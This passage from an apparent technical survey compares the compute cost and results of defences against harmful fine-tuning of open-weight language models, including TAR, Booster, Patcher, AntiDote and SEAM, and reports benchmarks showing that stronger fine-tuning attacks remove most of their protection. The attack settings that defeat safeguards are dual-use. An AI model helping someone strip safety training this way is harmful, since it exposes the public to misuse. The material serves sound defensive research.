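Another reason to remove the reference model, besides saving compute and memory, is that DPO rewards a change relative to that model. The loss can therefore be low while the rejected answer is still more probable than the preferred one. After DPO training on a general helpfulness dataset, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half the training pairs. If the same happened with safety data, a model could have a low DPO loss and still favour many of the harmful answers.

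ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary SFT. Let p(y) be the exponential of the average log-probability per token, and odds(y) = p(y) / (1 − p(y)). The loss is

−log p(y⁺) − λ log σ( log [ odds(y⁺) / odds(y⁻) ] )

The first term is the SFT loss on the preferred answer, and λ sets the strength of the preference term. The SFT term needs no extra pass because the software has already computed p(y⁺).

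On Llama-3-8B with eight H100s, Meng and colleagues found that SimPO took roughly 20 per cent less time than a standard DPO implementation and used about 10 per cent less peak memory per GPU. The time saving agrees with the saving expected from counting operations in full-parameter training, which is 25 per cent, or 20 per cent if the software recomputed activations. The memory saving is at most 8 GB per 80 GB card. A full reference model takes 16 GB, so the software had probably split it across the cards.

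Hong and colleagues discuss ORPO's efficiency by counting forward computations, not by measuring time or memory. ORPO needs two per pair, one for each answer, while DPO needs four. This doesn't halve the total training computation, because the backward computations remain. By the operation count, ORPO uses 25 per cent less computation than DPO with full-parameter training and 33 per cent less with LoRA, the same savings as SimPO.

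ORPO can also start from a model that has had no SFT, which would save that stage. However, Meng and colleagues got better results when they ran SFT first. A developer hardening a finished chat model would not get this saving, because the model has already been through SFT.

The search for good settings could cancel out the time SimPO saves. Meng and colleagues list four learning rates for every method, three values of β for DPO, and two values of β and six of γ for SimPO. Trying every combination would take 12 runs for DPO and 48 for SimPO. With each SimPO run taking 80 per cent as long as a DPO run, the SimPO search would still take more than three times as long.

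### Keeping DPO without paying for a second model

The reference model never changes in ordinary DPO, so its probabilities for a given pair don't change either. A developer can compute them once:

1. Run the original model over every pair, without gradients.
2. Save two numbers per pair, the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers.
3. Remove the reference model from the GPU and train with the saved numbers.

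For 20,000 pairs, the saved numbers take 160 KB. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO can match SimPO's memory use if the reference computations run separately. The time saved depends on how many passes training makes through the data. With one pass, the reference model still processes every pair once, so the total work is unchanged. With three passes, it adds an average of 0.67N operations per token instead of 2N.

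With LoRA, a developer can instead switch the adapter off and use the frozen weights as the reference. PyTorch's *disable_adapter* documentation describes a function for this. The software runs the pair without gradients while the adapter is off, then switches it back on for the training pass. This saves the 14 GB needed for a second copy but not the extra forward computation. The table shows what each option requires for a 7-billion-parameter model, assuming three passes through the data.

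| Objective | Extra weights (GB) | Operations per token, full-parameter | Operations per token, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, separate reference model | 14 | 8N | 6N |
| DPO, adapter switched off | 0 | – | 6N |
| DPO, probabilities computed beforehand | 0 | 6.7N | 4.7N |
| SimPO or ORPO | 0 | 6N | 4N |

With LoRA and saved reference probabilities, DPO takes only 17 per cent more operations than SimPO. Saving them would help even more in a defence that evaluates the DPO loss at several sets of weights, as TAR does along a simulated attack, because the reference probabilities are the same for each set.

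Saved probabilities are valid only for the exact text used to compute them. If the training generates new answers as it goes, or the developer changes the prompt format or the maximum length, the software has to compute them again. In Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a widely used implementation, precomputing the probabilities doesn't work with streamed datasets or with Liger Kernel, a set of faster GPU routines that, according to the documentation, cuts memory use by 60 per cent. A developer short of memory would have to test whether precomputing or Liger Kernel saves more.

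Both methods also fail if the reference changes during training. Some developers want it to change because a fixed reference resembles the model less and less as training continues. Hugging Face's software can blend the current model into the reference, by default every 512 steps with a weight of 0.6, but this requires a separate copy of the model.

Switching the adapter off gives the wrong reference if the starting model already depends on an adapter. Suppose a developer taught the model to follow instructions with LoRA and now continues training the same adapter with DPO. Without the adapter, the model is the one from before the instruction training. An older version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation suggests two remedies:

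- Merge the adapter into the weights and train a new one on top. With 4-bit weights, a straightforward merge lowers performance by 1 to 2 per cent.
- Load the old adapter twice, train one copy and leave the other frozen as the reference. For a rank-32 adapter with 25 million parameters, the frozen copy takes about 50 MB at 16 bits.

The loss at the first step reveals most of these mistakes. It should be 0.69 on every pair, apart from rounding errors, because training hasn't changed the model yet. A clearly different value means the reference is not the starting model or the two models processed different text.

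### Whether the reference model prevents drift

The strongest argument for using a reference model is that it limits drift, the loss of behaviour the developer wanted to keep. Rafailov and colleagues note that the KL penalty in RLHF keeps the model close to the text on which the reward scores are accurate and stops it from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a model trained with SimPO, which uses no reference model, has more freedom to collapse or drift.

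Meng and colleagues found that models trained with SimPO kept a fairly small KL divergence from the starting model, even without a penalty on it. They credit a low learning rate, varied training data and the general robustness of language models. They concede that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its answers degenerate. Safety training on harmful prompts alone lacks varied data, so their result may not apply there.

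But the reference model in DPO is also a weak constraint. The loss uses it only on the prompts in the dataset, so it doesn't directly limit changes in the model's mathematical ability or general knowledge. It also doesn't fix the probabilities of the answers in the dataset, since the loss stays the same if the log-probabilities of the refusal and the harmful answer both fall by 50.

Mou and colleagues also tested DPO in their comparison of LoRA and full-parameter safety training. The "safety data" runs used 4,000 pairs based on jailbreaks, and the mixed runs added 12,000 pairs about helpfulness. Each cell gives the jailbreak success rate (lower is safer), then the score on a general knowledge test, both in per cent.

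| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.05 / 70.43 | 18.30 / 54.48 | 56.70 / 56.81 |
| DPO, full-parameter, safety data | 15.95 / 69.98 | 6.45 / 11.83 | 0.05 / 0.16 |
| DPO, full-parameter, mixed data | 29.95 / 70.50 | 21.15 / 54.98 | 37.20 / 53.04 |
| DPO, LoRA, safety data | 29.40 / 70.20 | 11.15 / 54.40 | 40.00 / 55.12 |
| SFT, LoRA, safety data | 7.80 / 69.47 | 0.45 / 53.49 | 7.15 / 53.36 |

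Full-parameter DPO on safety data eliminated Mistral's knowledge score and most of Llama's, despite the reference model. Either adding the harmless pairs or training with LoRA prevented nearly all of that loss. The harmless pairs require far more compute than a reference model because they quadruple the size of the dataset, while the reference model adds a third to the compute. The harmless pairs also weakened the protection, and Llama became slightly easier to jailbreak than before training.

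SimPO and ORPO only partly replace the function of the reference model. SimPO's length normalisation, the division by |y|, mainly stops the model from favouring long answers. When Meng and colleagues removed it, a Mistral model produced long, repetitive text, and its win rate on an instruction-following benchmark fell from 21.5 to 11.9 per cent, below DPO's 15.1. ORPO's SFT term stops refusals from becoming less probable, which the DPO loss permits. But neither term includes the model's original behaviour on harmless prompts, so a developer training only on safety data would still need to add some harmless examples or to use LoRA. A developer can also keep the reference model and add length normalisation or an SFT term to DPO. Hugging Face's software supports both.

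### What the safety comparisons show

Preference training may not be worth the extra compute for teaching simple refusals. In LoRA experiments by Mou and colleagues, DPO left jailbreak success about 4 to 25 times as high as SFT did, although it kept the knowledge score 0.7 to 1.8 points higher. DPO would also have taken about three times as many operations as SFT if the two answers in each pair were equally long.

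*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six objectives for fine-tuning on harmless tasks, all with LoRA. With up to 50,000 training tokens, the models were about equally easy to jailbreak. With 200,000 or more, SFT and DPO made Llama-3.1-8B increasingly vulnerable, while ORPO had a much smaller effect. However, ORPO's advantage is clear mainly on the mathematics task, where jailbreaks succeeded 6.8 per cent of the time after ORPO and 9.1 per cent after DPO, averaged over all training lengths. On the other three tasks, the two differed by at most 0.6 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

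This comparison doesn't test the reference model either, because the paper's DPO formula leaves it out. As written, DPO and ORPO compare the two answers in the same way and differ mainly in ORPO's SFT term. If the experiments followed these formulas, they suggest that the SFT term helps, but that the model learns somewhat less. At 800,000 tokens, ORPO reached 60.0 per cent accuracy in mathematics, while SFT with a changed prompt reached 73.5 per cent at nearly the same jailbreak success rate.

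In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the safety behaviour of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and then tried to restore it with six methods, including DPO, ORPO and LoRA-based SFT. ORPO was the most effective at removing safety, while DPO generally restored the most, with some loss of general ability. But DPO was no longer the best at restoring safety when an attacker had fine-tuned the model with ordinary LoRA, which is probably the most common case for a hosting company.

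Zhang and colleagues also alternated attack and repair over several rounds and found that both became harder, while general ability declined. Of the three studies, this one comes closest to measuring resistance to harmful fine-tuning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a reference model. None of the three tested SimPO.

A developer can run the missing comparison with little compute. On the 20,000 pairs in the earlier example, one LoRA run each with SFT, DPO, SimPO and ORPO would take about three H100 GPU-hours at 20 per cent utilisation, excluding any tuning of settings. A full-parameter test attack on each of the four models would add about two more.

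## Simulating long attacks at an affordable cost

Booster simulates one harmful training step, but a real attacker may take hundreds or thousands. A model can resist the first step and fail at the fiftieth, so some defenders simulate much longer attacks. This takes far more compute because an attack starts from the model's current weights, which change with every defence update. Strictly, the defender should rerun the whole attack before each update. With an attack of T steps, each update then takes at least T + 2 passes: T for the attack, one to measure the damage and one on harmless data. A 64-step attack needs at least 66 passes per update, compared with Booster's three.

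Longer simulated attacks protect better. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* trained models against simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each model for 1,000 steps. The longer the simulated attacks, the longer the real attacker's loss stayed high. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* reports similar results for a defence called Patcher. Simulated attacks of 50 steps gave no robust protection against a 2,000-step attack. Protection improved quickly as the simulated attacks were lengthened to 300 steps and only slowly after that, perhaps because the simulated and real attacks used different data and became less alike.

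### TAR's two loops

TAR (tampering attack resistance) has an inner loop that simulates the attack and an outer loop that updates the defended model. Its developers used it for two purposes: to keep a model from relearning knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and to preserve refusals. If D is a loss that is low when the attacked model is still safe, and R is a loss on harmless text, TAR minimises

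λ₁ × average of D(attacked weights) + λ₂ × R(w)

R includes a penalty for moving the model's internal representations of harmless text away from those of the starting model. Before the loops begin, the developer installs an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. Each update then has four steps:

1. Start a simulated attack from the current weights and train on harmful data for 64 steps.
2. At several points along the attack, compute the gradient of D on a batch that the attack doesn't use, and add it to a running sum.
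3. Restore the original weights and compute the gradient of R on harmless data.
4. Combine the gradients and update the original weights.

The exact gradient in step 2 would take a great deal of compute and memory. The attacked weights depend on the original ones through 64 successive updates, so the derivative is a product of 64 matrices, each containing a Hessian. TAR instead treats the total change in the weights as a constant, the same first-order shortcut that Booster uses for its single step. It can then apply the gradient at the attacked weights directly to the original weights.

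The choice of D mattered a great deal. When D was the negative of the attacker's loss, which is meant to make harmful text as hard to learn as possible, the model learned to raise that loss in the first few steps, and the attacker then recovered. For weapons knowledge, the researchers switched to entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. Training for high entropy after the attack eventually kept the attacker's loss high at all 64 steps.

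For refusals, D is the DPO loss. The simulated attacker trains on harmful answers, and the DPO loss at the attacked weights is low if the model still prefers refusals. The researchers computed the reference model's probabilities before training.

### Counting TAR's attack steps

Ideally, the defender would train against attacks of many lengths. Running a separate attack of every length from 1 to 64 steps would take 2,080 steps per update. But a 64-step attack passes through the end points of 63 shorter ones, so TAR runs one attack and uses the points along it. In the paper's example, D is evaluated at every fourth step, which makes 16 evaluations. These 16 points are less varied than separate attacks would be because they all come from the same sequence of data.

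The knowledge experiments used 750 updates. For each attack sampled per update, this gives:

- 750 × 64 = 48,000 attack steps
- 750 × 16 = 12,000 evaluations of D
- 750 passes on harmless data

The total is 60,750 passes, or 81 per update. If every update sampled three attacks, the first two numbers would triple. The refusal experiments used only 100 updates, or 6,400 attack steps per sampled attack.

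The paper doesn't report how long the 8-billion-parameter Llama model took to train on its eight A100s, but the time for the attack steps can be roughly estimated. With batches of 64, 48,000 steps process about 3.1 million examples. Assuming 256 tokens per example, the limit for one of the datasets, and 20 per cent utilisation, this would take about 170 GPU-hours, or 21 hours on the eight cards. The evaluations of D would add to this.

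The computation made the model substantially more resistant to attacks aimed at weapons knowledge. After 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most of them 500 steps long, the TAR model averaged 35.2 per cent on multiple-choice biosecurity questions. The undefended model scored 70.5 per cent, four other defences scored 61.3 to 66.0, and guessing would give 25.

The refusal results are much weaker. After five attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded against the TAR model 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for the original Llama model. Before any attack, they succeeded 31.4 per cent of the time against TAR and 14.7 per cent against the original, so the defence made the released model easier to jailbreak. It also reduced the model's general ability somewhat.

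TAR's protection also depends on which attacks the developer simulates. An early version failed against an attacker who trained on harmless and harmful data, one after the other. Adding such an attack to the simulations lowered accuracy after that attack from 58.7 to 29.7 per cent, and the average over all 26 attacks from 44.9 to 35.2 per cent. None of the simulated attacks used LoRA, and protection against LoRA attacks varied. When one experiment repeated an attack with the data in five different orders, protection was consistent for the first 500 steps but varied over the next 500.

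### Reusing one attack for many updates

Patcher runs a long attack once and then trains against it for many updates. The attack vector δ is the total change that the attack made to the weights. Writing f for the loss on safe answers, the defender minimises

α f(w + δ) + (1 − α) f(w)

The first term trains the model to refuse even when someone adds the attack vector to its weights, and the second keeps the unattacked model safe. The researchers set α to 0.5. At 1.0, the model resisted attacks better but could become incoherent. Each loop of the algorithm goes as follows:

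1. Copy the current weights and train the copy on harmful answers for 300 steps.
2. Subtract the current weights from the attacked ones. The difference is δ.
3. Make 1,000 defence updates with this δ, then discard it and start the next loop.

The default is 15 loops, with a total of 4,500 attack steps and 15,000 defence updates, or 0.3 attack steps per update, compared with TAR's 64. Running a new 300-step attack for every update would take 4.5 million attack steps.

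A defence update takes two passes, one at w + δ and one at w, so Patcher takes about 2.3 passes per update including the attack. The next table compares pass counts like this one with the published measurements.

| Method | Passes per update | Time (hours) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 1.00 | 35.03 |
| Vaccine | 2 | 1.33 | 35.50 |
| Booster | 3 | 3.32 | 54.25 |
| TAR | – | 2.50 | 70.57 |
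| Patcher | 2.3 | 2.25 | 44.05 |
| Patcher, parallel version | – | 1.55 | 90.97 in total |

The model was almost certainly Qwen2.5-1.5B, which the researchers used for their main tests. At 16 bytes per parameter, it needs 24 GB before activations, which is consistent with the SFT figure. The other two models they tested, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, would need 64 and 128 GB.

The count predicts Patcher's time almost exactly, though this may be partly luck, since it is far off for Vaccine. The earlier Vaccine ratios of 1.8 to 2.1 came from LoRA runs. Here the optimiser updates every weight once per step, regardless of the number of passes, so a second pass adds proportionally less time. Booster and Patcher don't benefit as much, probably because they also shift all the weights and then shift them back.

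TAR ran 250 updates and sampled from three simulated attackers. If every update had used all three, the attack steps alone would have taken 3.2 hours at the speed of SFT, so each update probably used one.

The parallel version of Patcher runs the simulated attack on one GPU while another trains the defence against an attack on slightly older weights. It finishes 31 per cent sooner than the ordinary version. But if each process has one GPU, it takes 3.1 GPU-hours instead of 2.25, so a developer who rents GPUs by the hour would pay more. It protected the model about as well as the ordinary version on one set of harmful prompts but less well on another, where attacks succeeded 26.1 per cent of the time instead of 18.1.

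No compute or memory figures are available for Patcher on the two larger models. With its default settings, Patcher would take roughly 10 H100 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters, assuming 512 tokens per example and 10 per cent utilisation. This is far less than the estimate for TAR, mainly because Patcher uses batches of 4 instead of 64. Memory would be the harder problem. The attack vector has one number per weight, so it adds 16 GB at 16 bits or 32 GB at 32 bits to the 128 GB already needed before activations. TAR repeatedly ran out of memory when the same researchers tried it at this size.

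### How long one attack stays useful

Reuse works only while the old attack still resembles the one an attacker would make against the updated model. The researchers derive an upper limit on the relative error in the training gradient. Reusing an attack for k updates adds a term of about

η² × M₁ × M₂ × T × k

where η is the learning rate, T is the length of the attack, and M₁ and M₂ limit how quickly the harmful and safe gradients change as the weights move. The learning rate was 10⁻⁵, so η² is tiny. This helps explain why reuse can work at all, but it doesn't tell a developer how large k can be, because nobody knows M₁ and M₂ for a real model. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, a version of Adam.

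The experiments are more useful. They measured attack success, the percentage of harmful requests from the AdvBench, BeaverTails and HEx-PHI collections that the fine-tuned model fully carries out.

| Updates per attack | Attack steps per update | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5 | 8.8 | 13.9 | 16.6 |
| 500 | 0.6 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 26.5 |

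The default of renewing the attack every 1,000 updates looks like a poor choice. Renewing it every 500 updates takes 2.6 passes per update instead of 2.3, or 13 per cent more computation, and lowers attack success by 6 to 8 points. Renewing it every 200 updates takes 3.5 passes and changes the results by only about 2 points, sometimes for the worse.

### Defences against full-parameter attacks

Most of the earlier results for Vaccine and Booster came from attacks through LoRA adapters. The Patcher experiments used full-parameter attacks, each with 2,000 training steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. The table gives attack success on AdvBench, in per cent, for harmful examples from three sources.

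| Method | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Toxic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 56.0 | 70.4 | 76.1 |
| Vaccine | 72.6 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 68.2 | 77.7 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 92.1 | 97.0 |
| Patcher | 18.2 | 37.1 | 71.4 |

Booster did no better than SFT, and Vaccine did worse. In its creators' test with adapters, Booster had cut the harmful score from 33.7 to 8.3. A developer who releases weights therefore can't rely on the adapter results.

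The kind of attack is only part of the explanation. Judging by its memory use, Booster trained all the weights here, so its simulated step wasn't limited to low-rank changes. It still failed, and it also failed against stronger adapter attacks. With rank-128 adapters and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, attacks succeeded 12.0 per cent of the time against Booster and 8.9 per cent against SFT, averaged over the three sets of prompts. At five times that learning rate, the figures were 74.2 and 73.9 per cent. Simulating a single step seems too little to prepare a model for any strong attack, with or without adapters.

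TAR's results are hard to interpret because the researchers used very different settings from TAR's developers, which could have damaged the model. They gave D a weight of 4, where the developers had used 0.1 for refusals, and they used much smaller batches. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they tested the version that TAR's developers had released. Attacks on it succeeded 80.8 per cent of the time on AdvBench, compared with 90.7 per cent for SFT, but on BeaverTails prompts it was still worse than SFT.

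Patcher's advantage is largest in the first column, where the real attack used the same source of data as the simulated ones. With harmful examples from Toxic-DPO, it was only 4.7 points better than SFT on AdvBench. Its protection was weaker on the larger models, where attacks succeeded 33.1 per cent of the time on Qwen3-4B and 56.4 per cent on the Llama model, although SFT did much worse on both. Raising the attacker's learning rate from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ brought average attack success over the three prompt sets to 64.4 per cent for Patcher and 79.9 per cent for SFT. An attacker who started with DPO and then switched to SFT did about equally well against both defences.

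The size of Patcher's advantage also depends on which model judges the answers. The researchers first used the language model Qwen3-Max as the judge. Its three scores after the BeaverTails attack average 51.1 per cent for SFT and 20.9 per cent for Patcher. They then repeated the evaluation with four other models as judges.

| Judge | SFT | Booster | Patcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 51.1 | 54.9 | 20.9 |
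| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6 | 38.2 | 16.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4 | 35.1 | 15.7 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 13.5 | 24.5 | 10.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.5 | 27.6 | 11.5 |

Patcher ranks first with every judge, but its lead over SFT shrinks from 30 points to between 3 and 6. A student checked some of the answers by hand and found that about a fifth to a quarter of those Qwen3-Max had labeled harmful were not. The evidence that Booster fails is stronger, because it falls further behind SFT with the other four judges than with Qwen3-Max. Patcher takes a little over twice the training time and may be only modestly better than ordinary safety training.

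### Generating the attack with a second network

Sanyal, Ray and Mandal (2026), in *AntiDote*, replace the simulated fine-tuning with a second, smaller network that produces an attack directly. (Their method has no connection with Antidote, the pruning repair.) The second network is a hypernetwork, a network whose output is weights for another network. It reads the activations of one of the defended model's layers while the model processes a harmful prompt, and outputs a LoRA adapter for that layer. Training alternates between the two networks:

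1. Freeze the defended model and train the hypernetwork, so that a model with its adapters prefers harmful answers to safe ones.
2. Freeze the hypernetwork and train the defended model's own adapter, so that the model prefers the safe answers even with the harmful adapters attached.
3. In the same phase, remove the harmful adapters and train on harmless tasks, with a KL penalty for departing from the original model's answers.

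The hypernetwork keeps learning, so the attacks adapt as the defence improves. Sanyal and colleagues argue that it produces an attack orders of magnitude faster than even one step of fine-tuning. That is true of a finished hypernetwork, but training it also takes computation because its gradients must pass back through the large model. Updating each network once takes two passes on pairs of answers, one on harmless text, and some forward computations. If a pair counts as two passes, the total is a little over five, which is more than Booster's three but far below TAR's 81.

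Sanyal and colleagues measured 73.6 GB of memory for AntiDote on a 12-billion-parameter model, compared with 82.5 GB for Booster. They describe AntiDote as nearly as fast as Booster but don't report its running time in hours. If the two take about the same time, the Booster ratios from other papers suggest that AntiDote takes three to five times as long as SFT. The experiments ran on three A6000 cards with 48 GB each, so the 12-billion-parameter model needed at least two.

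They tested ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on fine-tuning data that was 20 per cent harmful. These are the harmful scores for four of the models.

| Model | SFT | TAR | Booster | AntiDote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.7 | 25.8 | 8.3 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1 | 28.5 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 39.4 | 29.8 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.2 | 33.0 | 13.5 | 9.8 |

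Across all ten, AntiDote was at most 3.7 points better than Booster, and on Aya it was slightly worse. Booster therefore achieved nearly all of AntiDote's improvement over SFT.

Sanyal and colleagues assume an attacker who can change every weight, but the hypernetwork produces only low-rank changes. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* counts AntiDote among the defences designed mainly for adapter attacks and leaves it out of the full-parameter comparison. Given Booster's results in that comparison, AntiDote's good scores are weak evidence that it would withstand a full-parameter attack.

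### Making harmful training damage the model

A defender can also avoid simulating a long attack by changing the direction in which every harmful step takes the model. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, call their method SEAM. Like CTRAP, it tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Let a be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and b the gradient on harmless ones. If the two point in opposite directions, every step that makes the model better at harmful answers makes it worse at everything else, and a longer attack does more damage. SEAM minimises

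f(w) − h(w) + β cos(a, b)

where f is the loss on refusals, h is the loss on harmful answers and β is 0.01. The cosine is −1 when the gradients are exactly opposed. The middle term makes the model worse at harmful answers from the start, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage on the way. In practice, Wang and colleagues use a logarithm of this term to keep it from overwhelming the others.

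The cosine is itself made of gradients, so differentiating it requires Hessians. However, SEAM needs only the product of a Hessian and one particular direction, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move that way. Two gradients a short distance apart give a good estimate. Write ā and b̄ for the gradients scaled to length one, c for their cosine and ε for the distance. The estimate is

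(1/ε) × { [b(w + ε(ā − c b̄)) − b(w)] / ‖b‖ + [a(w + ε(b̄ − c ā)) − a(w)] / ‖a‖ }

This requires computing the harmful and harmless gradients at the original weights and again at slightly moved weights, four gradients in total. Refusals and the middle term each add one more, so an update takes six passes, compared with two without the cosine. Wang and colleagues found that including the cosine made training take 3.1 times as long, close to the predicted factor of three. Six other methods in their comparison took between 0.5 and 1.2 times as long as SEAM. These ratios depend on how many updates each method made, and SEAM made only 500.

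Their cost comparison doesn't cover memory. A careful implementation would need to hold a, b and a running sum in memory, which is two more gradients than SFT holds. For full-parameter training of a 7-billion-parameter model, those two gradients would add 28 GB.

The error in the estimate grows with the distance ε, but if ε is too small, rounding makes the subtraction inaccurate. Wang and colleagues used 0.001, and found that 0.000001 and values of 0.01 or more either damaged the model or weakened the defence. Spread over 7 billion weights, a distance of 0.001 moves the average weight by only about 10⁻⁸. A 16-bit format would round most of these changes away, so a developer should probably keep 32-bit weights for the passes that use the moved weights.

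To test whether the protection extends to new kinds of harm, Wang and colleagues trained SEAM on seven categories of harmful request and attacked it with the remaining categories. The harmfulness score is the average of a classifier's ratings. General ability is the average score on four standard tests, which was 50.9 before the attack.

| Attacker's learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, SEAM |
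|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 27.1 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 78.5 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 79.2 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 79.6 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 77.5 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

Stronger attacks do more damage to the model, as intended, and the weakest attack is the most successful. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 while its general ability stays above 30, and the weakest attack narrowly met that definition. SEAM also held up when they varied the number of harmful examples, the optimiser and the choice between LoRA and full-parameter training, so it has had more full-parameter tests than AntiDote.

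An attacker could try to preserve the model's general ability by also training on harmless data. With a dataset that was 20 per cent harmful, general ability stayed at 50.8, but harmfulness reached only 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the undefended model. Wang and colleagues leave open whether an attack designed to preserve general ability would do better, and they haven't tested very large models.

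No published experiment seems to compare Patcher, AntiDote and SEAM with one another. A developer with one 7- or 8-billion-parameter model to release could probably try both Patcher and SEAM if their hardware has enough memory for full-parameter training, since each run takes from a few GPU-hours to a few tens of GPU-hours.

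## Checking the protection and deciding whether to deploy

Most of the harmful scores so far come from a defence's own developers, who also chose the attack and how long it lasted. A real attacker could choose differently. When two studies from 2026 tested defences with this in mind, most of the protection disappeared.

### TamperBench

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. Eight are forms of fine-tuning, on harmful or harmless data, and the ninth disturbs the model's internal representations while it answers. For each model and each kind of fine-tuning, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most damaging one. A judge scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether answers complied and how specific and convincing they were. The search rejected any attack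 that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with ten options per question, by more than 10 per cent, because an attacker has little use for a model that has lost much of its ability.

All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the TAR model got only 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45 per cent for the undefended model. Some of that loss occurred because the model often failed to give its answer as a letter, but a more lenient grader still gave it only 24 per cent.

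Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, Booster and three other defences left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended model's. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. T-Vaccine and CTRL, a method that rewrites the training data, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, which is no better than guessing. Harmfulness after malicious attacks still averaged at least 0.70.

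The settings came from the original papers and may not suit newer models. That probably explains much of the lost ability. For example, ordinary SFT on CTRL's data did just as much damage as CTRL. It explains the lack of protection less well. The Booster implementation worked against a single attack on Llama-2-7B, lowering harmfulness from 0.18 to 0.03. But when Hossain and colleagues searched for better settings for Booster and a simplified TAR, harmfulness after the full-strength LoRA attack was still at least 0.82.

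The choice of judge matters here too. With a second judge, the released TAR model's average harmfulness was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. TAR therefore has some effect, but the model has lost much of its general ability.

The results were better against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2 per cent harmful data. With tuned settings, Booster lowered harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The simplified TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This test is closer to the situation of a company that hosts fine-tuning, which can limit the steps and screen the data. Li and colleagues also found that a defence's effectiveness depends on the model's architecture and how its developer aligned it, so a good result on one model is weak evidence that the defence will work on another.

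### Why protection wears off

*A Few Steps Further* examines fifteen defences and argues that each one prepares the model for a limited attacker, such as one who makes only small changes or trains for only a few steps. Nothing maintains the protection once somebody else is training the model. That applies to SEAM too, because its link between harmful learning and lost ability also comes from training that ends before release. A developer can't solve this by training for longer, because the attacker chooses the length of the attack after release.

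To test the argument, the researchers built six defences on each of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes at each of three learning rates, and measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points. Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 runs. The average increase was 0.372, but the count includes increases of any size, and the smallest was 0.022.

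The comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B, at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one ended at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, at the same stage of training as in the undefended model, so the defences often didn't delay it much. With Vaccine on Llama-2, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 while the model's general ability improved.

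One defence, VAA, held on the Zephyr model. It gives more weight to the safety examples a model forgets most easily, and it kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout. But the defended Zephyr started with a general ability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the original. On Qwen3-8B with VAA, harmfulness ended at 0.241, and general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255 during the attack. An attacker would gain little from that model, so this also counts as a partial success.

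Each run used one random seed and the same harmful dataset, and the researchers tested neither RepNoise nor SEAM. Neither study includes Patcher, which had only a modest lead over SFT with most judges. The argument about limited attackers would also apply to Patcher, since it prepares models for attacks of 300 steps.

### What the testing costs

Neither study gives a total in GPU-hours, but it can be estimated from the published settings. TamperBench's fine-tuning attacks use batches of 16 and run for between 16 and 1,024 steps. If the search tries the six permitted lengths equally often, a run averages 333 steps, or 1.6 million tokens at 300 tokens per example. For a 7-billion-parameter model, a LoRA run would take about 0.19 GPU-hours and a full-parameter run about 0.25, assuming gradient checkpointing and H100s at 10 per cent utilisation.

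Five of the eight fine-tuning attacks use LoRA and three train all the weights, so 320 runs take about 68 GPU-hours. The attack on internal representations adds one or two GPU-hours. Evaluating every run adds another 27 GPU-hours, at five minutes per evaluation.

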